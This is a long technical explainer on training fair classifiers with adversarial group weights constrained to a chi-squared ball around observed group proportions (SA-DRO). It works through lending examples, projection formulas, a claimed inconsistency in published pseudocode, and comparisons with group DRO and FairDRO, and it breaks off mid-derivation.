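# Training fair classifiers with adversarial group weights kept near the observed group proportions

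## Group fairness and training against the worst mix of groups

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. Developers train it on past records, and it can do well overall but much worse on a minority of the people it judges. Research on group fairness studies such differences between sensitive groups, which are defined by a protected attribute such as sex or race. One way to reduce the differences is to train the classifier against an adversary, a second procedure that raises the weights of the groups with the highest losses while keeping the weights within a fixed distance of the groups' actual shares of the data. *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* (Lei, Gohari and Farnia, 2024) gives the clearest version of this method, SA-DRO (sensitive attribute-based distributionally robust optimisation).

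### Why the average favours the larger group

Take a lender with records of 1,000 past loans, 800 to people in group A and 200 to people in group B. The group proportions p are then 0.8 and 0.2. For each record a loss function puts a number on how wrong the prediction was; in the simplest case the number is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The group loss L_s is the average of these numbers over group s. Plain training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss over the records as they come. For this lender the average is

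0.8 L_A + 0.2 L_B

so one percentage point of error in A costs as much as four points in B. Suppose the choice lies between a classifier that errs on 5% of A and 25% of B, and another that errs on 8% of A and 15% of B. The averages are 9.0% and 9.4%, and plain training takes the first. Counted in people, that is the right choice: the second makes 24 more mistakes in A and 20 fewer in B. It looks worse to anyone who thinks that a one-in-four error rate for B matters more than three extra points for A.

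Minimizing average loss can favour the larger group much more than the group proportions suggest. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) give an example where a model must predict the same number for everyone. The right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and the loss is the distance from the right answer. If one group is even slightly larger, the prediction with the lowest average loss is exactly that group's answer, and all of the error falls on the other group. The paper calls low average loss combined with high loss in a small group "representation disparity".

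The same thing happens in real networks. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise hair colour in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. They strongly penalised large model parameters to keep the network from memorising the photographs. With this penalty, plain training reached 95.7% accuracy on the whole training set but 40.4% on the combination of hair colour and sex with the lowest accuracy.

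### Three aims that share a name

Work on fairness pursues at least three different aims, and a classifier can meet one of them while failing the others.

Demographic parity asks for equal prediction rates. Predictions must be statistically independent of the group, so the lender has to approve the same share of A as of B, whatever share of each group would repay. Lei and colleagues measure violations with the difference of demographic parity (DDP), which adds up the gaps between each group's prediction rates and the overall rates:

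DDP = sum over predictions y and groups s of | P(Ŷ = y given S = s) − P(Ŷ = y) |

Here Ŷ is the prediction and S is the group. If the lender approves 60% of A and 40% of B, the overall approval rate is 56%. The two groups' approval rates differ from the overall rate by 0.04 and 0.16, their refusal rates differ by the same amounts, and DDP is the sum, 0.40. With two groups and two outcomes, the formula always gives twice the difference between the groups' approval rates. In its results, the SA-DRO paper seems to use the simple difference instead. It reports a DDP of 0.287 for a network with negative prediction rates of 46.0% and 74.7% for the two groups, where the formula would give 0.574.

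Equalized odds constrains error rates by requiring predictions to be independent of the group once the true label is fixed. Among people who would repay, the lender must approve the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would default. Equal opportunity is weaker and covers only the people who would repay. Suppose 70% of A and 50% of B would repay. A classifier that never errs satisfies equalized odds but misses parity by 20 points, and it can reach parity only by making mistakes. According to Lei and colleagues, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds in 2016 because they were concerned that pursuing parity can disproportionately raise the error rate in minority subgroups.

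The third aim is the lowest possible loss for the worst-off group. Hashimoto and colleagues take it from the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle judges an arrangement by the welfare of those who do worst under it, and they treat accurate prediction as the good to be distributed. This aim does not require equality. For example, a classifier might err on 5% of A and 15% of B, at the same rate among repayers and defaulters within each group. A second classifier errs on 15% of both groups, which satisfies equalized odds but only by levelling down, meaning that it narrows the gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. A third errs on 10% of A and 14% of B. The Rawlsian aim prefers the third, even though it is still unequal, because its error rate for B is the lowest of the three.

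The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) conflates helping the worst-off group with making groups equal. It correctly describes Rawlsian fairness as improving the position of the least advantaged group, but then formalises it as minimising the variance of average utility across groups. That variance is zero whenever all groups have the same average utility, even if it is low for all of them, so the formula expresses equality between groups.

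The usual tool for those aims is a fairness penalty. Training then minimises the average loss plus λF, where F measures how much the predictions depend on the group and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Approval counts change in jumps, which gradient-based training can't handle directly, so developers use smooth substitutes for F. One is mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero exactly when prediction and group are independent. The main alternative to a penalty is to give some groups more weight in the loss. In *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2023) judge that penalties can work very well when tuned, but are sensitive to the type of model and task. They consider reweighting easier to apply across models and tasks, though they find that most versions lack a sound argument that the chosen weights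 produce fairness.

### An adversary with a limited reach

Adversarial training supplies a rule for choosing the weights. Let the group weights q be non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and take the place of p, so that the training loss becomes the sum of q_s L_s. The adversary picks q to make this sum as large as possible, and the learner picks the model's parameters θ to make the adversary's best result as small as possible. A problem of this form, a minimum over one choice of a maximum over another, is a minimax problem. If the adversary may use any weights at all, the result is group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), with the objective

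min over θ of max over q of Σ q_s L_s(θ) = min over θ of max over s of L_s(θ)

The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the adversary maximizes the average by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Group DRO is therefore the third aim written as a training objective.

Training for the worst group can raise the loss for everyone else. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) prove that plain training can fall short for the worst group even with unlimited data. Their example has two equally large groups that the model cannot tell apart. Everyone in the first group has label 1, as do half the people in the second. Plain training settles on a probability of 3/4 for label 1, and training for the worst group settles on 1/2. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave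 to the true label. Training for the worst group instead of plain training lowers this loss from 0.84 to 0.69 for the second group, but raises it from 0.29 to 0.69 for the first, a much larger change.

A limit on the adversary gives a compromise between the two. It needs a measure of how far q lies from p, and the usual family of measures is the divergences, which compare the ratio q_s / p_s with 1 in every group and average the result. The chi-squared divergence squares the difference:

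D(q, p) = Σ (q_s − p_s)² / p_s

The name and scale of this distance vary between papers. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, call this form the "modified χ²-distance" and use "χ²-distance" for a version with q_s in the denominator. Other papers multiply the distance by one half.

The divergence ball of radius r is the set of all group weights q with D(q, p) ≤ r. For the lender, moving B's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 gives a divergence of 0.04/0.8 + 0.04/0.2 = 0.25, so a radius of 0.25 lets the adversary raise B's weight to at most 0.4. At those weights the lender's two classifiers score 13.0% and 10.8%, and the second is now better because its score is lower. At r = 4 the adversary can put all the weight on B, and the method becomes group DRO.

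These radii are far larger than sampling error would justify. Ben-Tal and colleagues derive the radius that makes a ball around the observed frequencies a confidence set for the true ones. With 1,000 loans and 95% confidence, their formula gives a radius of about 0.004, which lets B's weight move between roughly 17.5% and 22.5%. A lender who sets r at 0.25 is deciding how much B's losses should count, rather than allowing for error in B's measured share.

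With a fairness penalty added, the problem that SA-DRO sets out to solve is

min over θ of max over q with D(q, p) ≤ r of [ Σ q_s L_s(θ) + λF ]

The penalty pushes the classifier toward equal prediction rates across groups, while the group weights train it to have low loss under an unfavourable mix of groups. The method therefore serves two of the three aims at once, and these two may conflict.

Gradient descent is the standard method for the learner's side. The gradient has one number for each model parameter, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The procedure moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats, often many thousands of times. A number called the step size sets how far each move goes.

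The adversary instead uses gradient ascent, which moves the group weights in the direction that raises the loss. The weighted loss Σ q_s L_s grows by L_s for each unit of weight added to group s, so each step increases every group's weight in proportion to that group's loss. With losses of 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B and a step size of 1, one step changes the lender's weights from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.85, 0.45).

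Those two numbers add up to 1.3, so they are no longer valid weights. Projection replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. Here it subtracts 0.15 from each number, giving (0.7, 0.3), which lies within the ball of radius 0.25. If the losses stay the same, a second step and projection lead to (0.6, 0.4), on the edge of the ball. Without the limit, a third step would lead to (0.5, 0.5), but projection brings the weights back to (0.6, 0.4).

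### From robust optimisation to SA-DRO

Divergence balls came to this field from operations research, where researchers use robust optimisation to plan for the worst case within a set of uncertain inputs. Ben-Tal and colleagues, writing in *Management Science* in 2013, justified the balls statistically and showed that the resulting problems can be solved in practice. In *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, Namkoong and Duchi (2016) introduced a fast method for machine learning that treats training as a game, alternating between ascent on the weights and descent on the model. Their method gives each training example its own weight.

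Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that an adversary that can weight single examples has too much freedom to be useful in classification, so they put the weights on categories of data that the user chooses. Hashimoto and colleagues kept the weights on single examples and used them to protect groups with unrecorded membership.

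Mohri and colleagues applied the worst mix to federated learning, in which one model learns from data that stay on many separate devices, or "clients". They also applied the method to protected classes instead of clients, and used a bound on the error on new data to derive a chi-squared limit around the sample shares. More recently, *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) is also based on the premise that the true mix of clients may differ from their shares of the sample. Sagawa and colleagues applied group DRO, with no radius, to large neural networks and found that it needs strong regularisation to stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

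Jung and colleagues' FairDRO centres the ball of allowed group weights on equal weights and runs a separate adversary within each label class, which turns the worst case into a penalty on accuracy gaps between groups. SA-DRO centres the ball on the observed group proportions, as Hu and colleagues and Mohri and colleagues did earlier, and adds a demographic parity penalty.

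## The training algorithm, step by step

SA-DRO's training procedure, which Lei and colleagues give in pseudocode, alternates between two small updates. The learner updates the classifier's parameters θ to lower Σ q_s L_s(θ) + λF, and the adversary updates the group weights q within the divergence ball to raise it.

The paper's objective counts mistakes. Gradient descent cannot work with such a loss, because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no predictions, so the gradient is zero. The pseudocode does not specify the loss function, and a developer would normally choose a smooth one such as cross-entropy.

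### One round of training

The inputs are n training records, each with a person's features, true label and group. The developer chooses the radius r, the penalty strength λ, the divergence D, the dependence measure F, the number of rounds T and two step sizes, α for the model and β for the group weights. The group weights start at q = p, so the first model update is the same as in plain training with a fairness penalty.

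Each round then has four steps. In the form that follows from the objective, they are:

1. Compute the model gradient, Σ q_s ∇L_s(θ) + λ∇F, where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ.
2. Move the model downhill: θ ← θ − α × (model gradient).
3. Compute the weight gradient, which for group s is L_s(θ) + λ ∂F/∂q_s.
4. Move the group weights uphill and project them: q ← Π(q + β × weight gradient), where Π is the projection.

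After T rounds, the developer keeps θ and discards q. The classifier in the pseudocode takes only a person's features as input, so although training requires everyone's group, prediction doesn't unless the group is one of those features.

In step 1, L_s is an average over the n p_s records of group s, so each record has a weight of q_s / (n p_s) in the sum. Plain training on the lender's 1,000 loans gives every loan a weight of 0.001. With q at (0.6, 0.4), each loan to someone in group A has a weight of 0.6/800 = 0.00075, and each loan to someone in group B has a weight of 0.4/200 = 0.002. An error on a B loan then adds about 2.7 times as much to the loss as the same error on an A loan.

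The penalty F also needs a smooth substitute for raw approval rates. Cho, Hwang and Suh built one in *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation* (2020), one of the methods to which Lei and colleagues added their adversary. Kernel density estimation replaces each person's score with a narrow, smooth bump. The total area of the bumps above the approval cut-off approximates the approval rate. Because this area changes gradually with the parameters, gradient descent can reduce the gap in approval rates between groups.

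Step 3 uses the model that step 2 has just changed, so the adversary's update is based on the latest classifier. The gradient in this step has a second term, λ ∂F/∂q_s, which measures how much the measured unfairness would change with the group weights. The term is zero if the developer computes F on the records as collected. If F refers to the reweighted population, the term depends on the measure. For DDP with two groups it is still zero. Group A's approval rate differs from the overall rate by q_B times the gap between the groups, and group B's differs by q_A times the gap. Because the weights sum to 1, these two differences add up to the whole gap at any weights.

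Mutual information changes with the weights. If the lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the mutual information between approval and group is 0.013 at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and 0.019 at (0.6, 0.4), using natural logarithms. An adversary with this penalty would increase its objective by moving toward equal weights even if both groups had the same loss.

### Projection onto the divergence ball

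The ascent in step 4 gives a point v = q + β × (weight gradient), which is usually not a valid set of group weights. Valid weights are non-negative, add up to 1 (so they lie in the probability simplex), and satisfy D(q, p) ≤ r.

The published projection step mentions only the divergence limit. The objective defines q as a probability distribution, which implies that the weights must also be nonnegative and add up to 1, but a programmer who implemented the step as written would get a different method. Suppose the lender's groups A and B have losses of 0.3 and 0.6, and r is 0.25. If the weights don't have to add up to 1, the adversary maximizes the weighted loss by raising both, to about 1.12 and 0.36. B's share of the total is only 24%, whereas the correct ball allows up to 40%.

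Projection finds the permitted q with the smallest squared distance from v. The standard tool for such a problem is a Lagrange multiplier, a price on breaking a constraint. With a price μ ≥ 0 on divergence and a price ν on the sum of the weights, the quantity to minimise is

½ Σ (q_s − v_s)² + μ [ Σ (q_s − p_s)² / p_s − r ] + ν [ Σ q_s − 1 ]

At the minimum the derivative with respect to each positive q_s is zero:

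q_s − v_s + 2μ (q_s − p_s) / p_s + ν = 0

Collecting the terms in q_s, and replacing any negative result with zero, gives

q_s = max( 0, (v_s + 2μ − ν) / (1 + 2μ/p_s) )

Bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains the answer, can find both unknowns in the formula, μ and ν. For any fixed μ, the weights fall as ν rises, so bisection can find the ν at which they add up to 1. The program begins with μ = 0, which ignores the divergence limit. If the resulting weights lie in the ball, they are the answer. Otherwise a larger μ moves them toward p, and a second bisection finds the μ at which their divergence is exactly r. Each trial takes one short calculation per group, so the projection takes very little time compared with a pass over the training data.

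The same formula, for any group whose weight stays above zero, can also be written as

q_s − p_s = (v_s − p_s − ν) × p_s / (p_s + 2μ)

The last factor is smaller for small groups, so the ball constraint limits their weights the most. For example, suppose there are three groups with proportions p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and losses (0.2, 0.4, 0.6), the weight step β is 0.5, and the radius is 0.05. One ascent step from p gives (0.8, 0.4, 0.4). Subtracting 0.2 from each weight makes them sum to 1 again and gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), but the divergence there is 0.114, more than twice the limit. Bisection gives μ ≈ 0.040 and ν ≈ 0.184, and the projected weights are about (0.625, 0.211, 0.164). The smallest group gains 0.064 instead of the 0.1 it would gain from subtraction alone. The middle group gains about 0.011 instead of staying at 0.2, because adding weight to a larger group increases the chi-squared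 divergence less.

With two groups, projection needs no bisection. The permitted weights form a line segment, and B's weight must lie between

p_B − √(r p_A p_B) and p_B + √(r p_A p_B)

For the lender at r = 0.25, these limits are 0 and 0.4. The program subtracts the same amount from both weights so that they add up to 1. If B's weight is then outside the limits, the program moves it to the nearer one.

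### A worked run

Suppose again that the lender's groups have losses of 0.3 and 0.6, and hold the model fixed to isolate the adversary. With β = 0.5, the ascent adds 0.15 to A's weight and 0.30 to B's. The projection then subtracts 0.225 from each, so B's weight rises by 0.075 per round until it reaches the limit. In general, the increase per round before the limit is β (L_B − L_A) / 2, so raising both losses by the same amount would not change it.

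| Round | B's weight before the limit | B's weight after the limit | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.200 | 0.3600 |
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.3825 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.4050 |
| 3 | 0.425 | 0.400 | 0.4200 |
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.400 | 0.4200 |

The general formula gives the same result in round 3. The point to project is v = (0.80, 0.65), and the multipliers are μ = 0.02 and ν = 0.21. A's weight is then 0.63/1.05 = 0.6, and B's is 0.48/1.2 = 0.4.

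In real training, the model changes along with the group weights. A one-parameter toy model shows how the two settle. It must predict the same number θ for everyone. The right answer is 0 for A and 1 for B, and the loss is the squared distance from that answer, so the group losses are θ² and (1 − θ)². Plain training, with no penalty, picks θ = 0.2, giving A a loss of 0.04 and B a loss of 0.64.

In this example, SA-DRO starts from that point with α = 0.25 and β = 0.5. The model gradient is 2(θ − q_B), so each descent step moves θ halfway to B's current weight. In the first round, θ stays at 0.2 and B's weight rises to 0.35. In the second, θ moves to 0.275 and B's weight reaches its limit of 0.4. After that, each round halves the distance between θ and 0.4.

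At θ = 0.4 the losses are 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B. B still has the higher loss, but the adversary can't raise B's weight any further, and the model has the lowest loss possible at those weights, so neither can improve its result. Lowering B's loss has raised the average loss over the records as collected from 0.16 to 0.20. With a radius of 0.5625 or more, the weights could reach (0.5, 0.5) and the final prediction would be 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 for both groups. Group DRO would give the same prediction here.

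### An inconsistency in the published pseudocode

Two lines of the pseudocode published by Lei and colleagues do not match the objective. The model gradient weights each record by q_s / n, but the objective requires q_s / (n p_s). The weight gradient divides a group's total loss by n, the number of all records, instead of by the number in the group, so apart from the penalty it gives p_s L_s instead of L_s. Both lines are gradients of Σ p_s q_s L_s, which counts the size of a group twice because q starts at p.

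For the lender, the first round would multiply the two group losses by 0.64 and 0.04, the squares of the group proportions. The method is meant to protect the smaller group, B, but it would give B 6% of the total weight, against 20% in plain training. Even if the adversary reached its limit of (0.6, 0.4), the multipliers would be 0.48 and 0.08, and B's share would be only 14%.

The adversary would also start by moving weight in the wrong direction, toward the group with the lower loss. With losses of 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, its gradient is 0.24 for A and 0.12 for B, so the first step at β = 0.5 raises A's weight to 0.83. If the losses stayed fixed, B's weight would fall by 0.03 each round and reach zero in the seventh. Weight moves toward B only when B's loss is more than four times A's.

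The problem would be minor if all groups were the same size. With ten such groups, the printed lines divide the loss part of both gradients by ten but leave the relative weights correct. A given λ would act as if it were ten times as strong, and the group weights would move more slowly. The distortion is serious when groups differ in size, which is the situation SA-DRO is meant for.

Both gradient lines are correct if their variable is a density ratio, w_s = q_s / p_s, instead of a group weight. The weighted loss Σ q_s L_s equals Σ p_s w_s L_s, which is the average over all records of each record's loss times its group's w_s, and its gradients match the printed ones. But a density ratio has to start at 1, and the pseudocode starts at p. The ratio would also need its own constraints, Σ p_s w_s = 1 and Σ p_s (w_s − 1)² ≤ r, whereas the printed projection measures the distance from p.

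A programmer can therefore repair the pseudocode either by dividing by p_s in the two gradient lines or by keeping those lines and changing the starting point and the projection. For fixed losses, both repairs lead to the same worst mix of groups, but at different speeds. In the lender's example with β = 0.5, the version with density ratios raises B's weight only from 0.2 to 0.2056 in the first round and takes 36 rounds to reach 0.4. The version with group weights reaches 0.4 in three rounds, so a step size tuned for one version would be badly wrong for the other.

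We cannot tell from the pseudocode which version produced the published results. The comparison above covers only the printed pseudocode, not the code that Lei and colleagues link to in a GitHub repository called Fairness-IB. Their experiments also replaced the radius with a penalty of ζ per unit of divergence, so the code they ran must differ from the pseudocode in at least that respect.

Indirect evidence suggests that the error is confined to the pseudocode. In a figure caption in an earlier version of the paper, Lei and colleagues write that the weights on the two groups' losses converge to the original distribution as the coefficient on the divergence rises. This follows from the objective, but the pseudocode as printed would make the effective weights approach the squares of the group proportions. Their results also show the adversary moving prediction rates toward those of the minority,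 which would be surprising if the program they ran had given the minority less weight than plain training does.

### Other ways to update the group weights

Projected gradient ascent is not the usual choice in robust optimisation. Jung and colleagues describe exponentiated gradient ascent as the canonical method for the adversary's side. It multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss, then divides by the total:

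q_s ← q_s exp(β L_s) / Σ_k q_k exp(β L_k)

The updated weights are always positive and add up to 1, so they stay in the probability simplex without any projection. The update therefore suits group DRO, which has no radius, and it also works when a penalty on divergence replaces the radius.

The exponentiated update multiplies each group's weight, so a small weight grows slowly. In the lender's example with β = 0.5, one step raises B's weight from 0.2 to 0.225, whereas projected ascent raises it to 0.275. If B made up only 1% of the records, one exponentiated step would raise its weight to 1.16%, while the additive step would still add 7.5 percentage points before the projection applied the limit. A weight of zero stays at zero under the exponentiated update but can grow under projected ascent.

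Exponentiated steps are much less convenient when the weights must stay within a radius of the observed proportions. In the lender's example, B's weight passes 0.4 in the seventh step and keeps rising unless the program stops it. With two groups, the program can cap the weight at 0.4. With more groups, it needs another projection. The one that suits exponentiated steps minimises relative entropy, a different measure of distance, so the formula derived above does not apply.

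FairDRO cannot use exponentiated steps because its weights can be negative. The weights must add up to 1 and stay within a ball centred on equal weights, but they need not be positive. With m groups, the adversary can reach negative weights once r exceeds 1/(m − 1), which is 1 for two groups and 1/3 for four. A negative weight reverses the descent step for that group, so the model moves toward a higher loss on it. Jung and colleagues deliberately allow this to penalise the group with the highest accuracy more strongly. In their run on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, the weight of the more accurate group fluctuated early in training and was sometimes negative before it settled.

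FairDRO's adversary uses a smoothed best response. At the end of each epoch, a full pass over the training data, the program computes the weights q* that maximise the weighted loss for the current model. No gradient steps are necessary, since a formula gives q* directly. The program then moves part of the way toward them:

q ← (1 − η) q + η q*, with η = 1 − t/T

Here t is the number of epochs completed before the current one, and T is the total number of epochs. The first update moves all the way to q*, and an update at the midpoint of training moves halfway there. Jung and colleagues trained for 70 epochs on tabular and image data, so their last update moves 1/70 of the way.

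The weights are smoothed because the best response can change abruptly. In the lender's ball, q* is (0.6, 0.4) whenever B's loss is higher, however slightly, and (1, 0) whenever A's is higher. If the losses are close and their order keeps changing, the weights jump between those extremes. Jung and colleagues saw this oscillation when they used the full best response, and found that smoothing gave steadier weights and better fairness. But some of that steadiness comes from the shrinking η, which makes the weights settle whether or not the model has reached a good solution. It also means that a change in the group losses near the end of training has little effect on the weights.

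Jung and colleagues also update the model more often than the weights. The model changes after every mini-batch, a small sample of records with equal numbers from each combination of group and label. The weights change once per epoch, using the losses of all training records. When they fine-tuned a language model for only three epochs, they updated the weights every 100 steps instead. The SA-DRO pseudocode uses all the records for every update of both the model and the weights, which is slow for large datasets. Switching to ordinary mini-batches would make the group losses noisy, because a batch of 128 records contains on average about one record from a group that makes up 1% of the data.

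FairDRO uses different losses for the model and the adversary. The model uses cross-entropy because it needs a gradient, but the adversary needs only one number per group and can use each group's error rate. Its weights then depend on errors rather than on the model's confidence. The drawback is that the procedure no longer solves a single minimax problem, because the model and the adversary optimise different quantities. Jung and colleagues note that the model's loss is an upper bound on the intended objective when the weights are at their maximising values and all positive. The bound is no longer guaranteed if any weight is negative.

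A best response is practical when a formula gives the maximising weights, as it does for a chi-squared ball when the fairness penalty does not depend on q. Projected ascent needs only a gradient and a projection, so it can also handle a penalty such as mutual information on the reweighted population. For fixed losses that differ between groups, projected ascent with a very large β reaches the best response in one step. A small β makes the weights change more slowly, which reduces the effect of noise but means the model trains for longer on weights that no longer match its losses.

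## How the radius sets the group weights

When the fairness penalty F does not depend on the group weights, λF is constant for the adversary, which then only has to maximise the weighted loss Σ q_s L_s within the ball. For a fixed model, a short formula solves this problem. The formula also reduces the minimax problem to minimising an ordinary loss function, in which the radius sets the strength of a penalty on unequal group losses.

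### The adversary's best weights

Let L̄ = Σ p_s L_s be the average loss over the records as collected, and let σ be the standard deviation of the group losses, with each group counted by its proportion:

σ² = Σ p_s (L_s − L̄)²

Write each weight as q_s = p_s (1 + u_s), so that u_s is the proportional change in the weight of group s. The weights add up to 1 only if Σ p_s u_s = 0, and the chi-squared divergence becomes Σ p_s u_s². The weighted loss is then

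Σ q_s L_s = L̄ + Σ p_s u_s (L_s − L̄)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most √(Σ p_s u_s²) × σ, which is at most √r σ. It reaches that value when each u_s is proportional to L_s − L̄ and the divergence is exactly r. The best weights and the resulting loss are therefore

q_s = p_s (1 + √r (L_s − L̄) / σ)

worst-case loss = L̄ + √r σ

If all groups have the same loss, σ is zero and every permitted set of weights gives the same result.

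The three groups in the earlier projection example had proportions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and losses (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). Their average loss is 0.28 and σ is 0.133. At r = 0.05 the best weights are about (0.606, 0.240, 0.154), which raise the weighted loss to 0.310. The second and third groups both gain weight because their losses are above the average.

With the penalty added back, the learner minimises

L̄ + √r σ + λF

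This is the average loss plus two terms, one that penalizes unequal group losses and one that penalizes unequal prediction rates. Hu and colleagues give the same decomposition without the fairness penalty, and treat σ as a measure of how sensitive the classifier is to changes in the mix of groups.

As long as all the weights are non-negative, the penalty on σ does not reward levelling down, which means raising the lower loss to bring the losses closer together. With such weights, raising a group's loss never lowers the weighted loss, whatever weights the adversary picks. For example, a lender's classifier with error rates of 8% and 15% never has a higher worst-case loss than one that errs on 15% of both groups.

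The formula itself can produce negative weights. This happens when some group's loss is more than σ/√r below the average, so the formula holds only up to

r = σ² / (L̄ − lowest group loss)²

In the three-group example, the limit is 2.75. If the losses were in the opposite order, so that the smallest group had the lowest loss, the limit would be 0.17. A radius of at most p_min / (1 − p_min), where p_min is the smallest group's proportion, stays within the limit whatever the losses are. In this example, that bound is 0.11.

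Above the limit, the adversary sets the weights of some low-loss groups to zero. The best weights then have the form p_s × max(0, a + b L_s), where a and b are chosen so that the weights add up to 1 and reach the full radius. If the radius is large enough, the group with the highest loss gets all the weight. In either case, the worst-case loss is below L̄ + √r σ. Hu and colleagues drop the non-negativity condition for simplicity, arguing that it often holds for small radii. But their experiments used a radius of 0.5, and with ten equally large groups the condition is guaranteed only up to 0.11.

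### The 80/20 case

With two groups, σ is √(p_A p_B) times the difference between their losses. For the lender's 80/20 split, σ is 0.4 times the difference, and the adversary can move up to 0.4√r of the weight to the group with the higher loss. The last two columns of the table give the worst-case loss of the lender's two classifiers, each labelled with its error rates on A and B.

| Radius r | B's weight if B has the higher loss | B's weight if A has the higher loss | Worst-case loss, 5% and 25% | Worst-case loss, 8% and 15% |
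|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 9.8% | 9.7% |
| 0.0625 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 11.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 13.0% | 10.8% |
| 0.5625 | 0.50 | 0 | 15.0% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 17.0% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 25.0% | 15.0% |

A radius of 0 gives plain training, 0.5625 allows equal weights, and 4 gives group DRO. The second classifier becomes the better one at a radius of about 0.006, only slightly more than the 0.004 that sampling error would justify for 1,000 loans. The lender's choice among larger radii therefore has very little effect on which of these two classifiers to choose.

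A smaller group needs a much larger radius to reach the same weight. If B made up 1% of the records, equal weights would require r = 24, and full weight on B would require r = 99. A radius of 0.5625 would raise B's weight only to 8.5%. A radius that one study found suitable is therefore a poor guide for a dataset with different group proportions.

The third column shows that the method does not always favour the minority. The adversary adds weight to the group with the higher loss, which can be the majority. In the Adult dataset, for example, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. According to counts from Jung and colleagues, 31% of the men earn that much but only 11% of the women. A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is therefore wrong about 31% of the men and 11% of the women, so the adversary would shift weight to the men, who already make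 up two thirds of the records.

The effect also depends on which group has the higher loss. At an 80/20 split, a radius of 0.25 lets the adversary double the minority's weight if the minority has the higher loss, but remove the minority from the weighted loss entirely if the majority does. In that case, only the fairness penalty would depend on predictions for the minority.

### A price on divergence instead of a radius

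With the price of ζ per unit of divergence that Lei and colleagues charged in their experiments, the adversary maximises Σ q_s L_s − ζ D(q, p). In terms of the proportional changes u_s, this is

L̄ + Σ p_s [ u_s (L_s − L̄) − ζ u_s² ]

Each bracket is a parabola in u_s that peaks at u_s = (L_s − L̄) / (2ζ). The peaks average to zero across the groups, so the weights still add up to 1. The solution is

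q_s = p_s (1 + (L_s − L̄) / (2ζ))

worst-case objective = L̄ + σ² / (4ζ)

which again holds as long as no weight is negative. With two groups, B's weight is

q_B = p_B + p_A p_B (L_B − L_A) / (2ζ)

The learner now pays for the variance of the group losses instead of their standard deviation. The divergence of the best weights from p is σ² / (4ζ²), so a price of ζ has the same effect as a radius of

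r = σ² / (4ζ²)

and a radius of r corresponds to a price of ζ = σ / (2√r). Since σ depends on the model, a fixed ζ gives a radius that differs between models. For the lender's first classifier, ζ = 0.08 raises B's weight to 0.4, as a radius of 0.25 would. The second classifier has a smaller gap in error rates, and the same price raises B's weight only to 0.27, which corresponds to a radius of 0.03.

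The same thing happens during training. In the one-parameter toy model with ζ = 0.1, the adversary's best weight on B is 0.68 at plain training's prediction of 0.2, an implied radius of 1.44. As the prediction moves toward B, the loss gap narrows and the implied radius shrinks. The classifier and adversary reach equilibrium at a prediction of about 0.38, where the implied radius is only 0.21.

The term σ² / (4ζ) also becomes very flat when the losses are nearly equal, so closing the last part of the gap barely reduces it. In the toy model, any radius of at least 0.5625 equalises the two losses, but no positive ζ does. Unlike the radius, ζ also depends on the units of the loss. Switching from natural to base-2 logarithms increases every cross-entropy loss by 44%, so ζ must increase by 44% to keep the same weights.

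In their main results, Lei and colleagues set ζ to 0.9 on data with an 80/20 split. The formula gives the minority a weight of 0.2 + 0.089 × (loss gap). If the loss is the error rate, the gap is at most 1 and the weight at most 0.29, while a more realistic gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.218. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but the weights would be equal only at a gap of 3.4, and a model that gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69. Yet on the COMPAS data the adversary raised the majority's rate of negative predictions from 46.3% to 61.6%, which is a large effect for such a small change in weights. One possible explanation is that the code scales the loss or the divergence differently, for instance by summing losses instead of averaging them.

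The same paper says that varying ζ moves the weights from the original proportions to uniform ones. The first half is right, since a very high penalty keeps q at p. But a penalty of zero gives group DRO, whose weights need not be equal. The weights can settle at equal values during training, but in the toy model they do so only because the two groups have losses of the same shape.

### Why the adversary weights groups and not single records

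Hu and colleagues cite a theorem about losses that count mistakes to argue against weighting single records. With such a loss, training against the worst-case record weights in a divergence ball ranks classifiers exactly as plain training does, until the worst-case loss reaches its maximum of 1.

The proof first replaces the adversary's weights on the mistakes with their average, and does the same for the correct predictions. This leaves the weighted loss unchanged and cannot increase the divergence, because a divergence is an average of a convex function. The adversary then has only two weights to choose, and the best choice depends only on the error rate.

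For the chi-squared divergence, the earlier formula gives the result directly if each record is its own group. With an error rate of e, the average loss is e and the variance is e(1 − e), so

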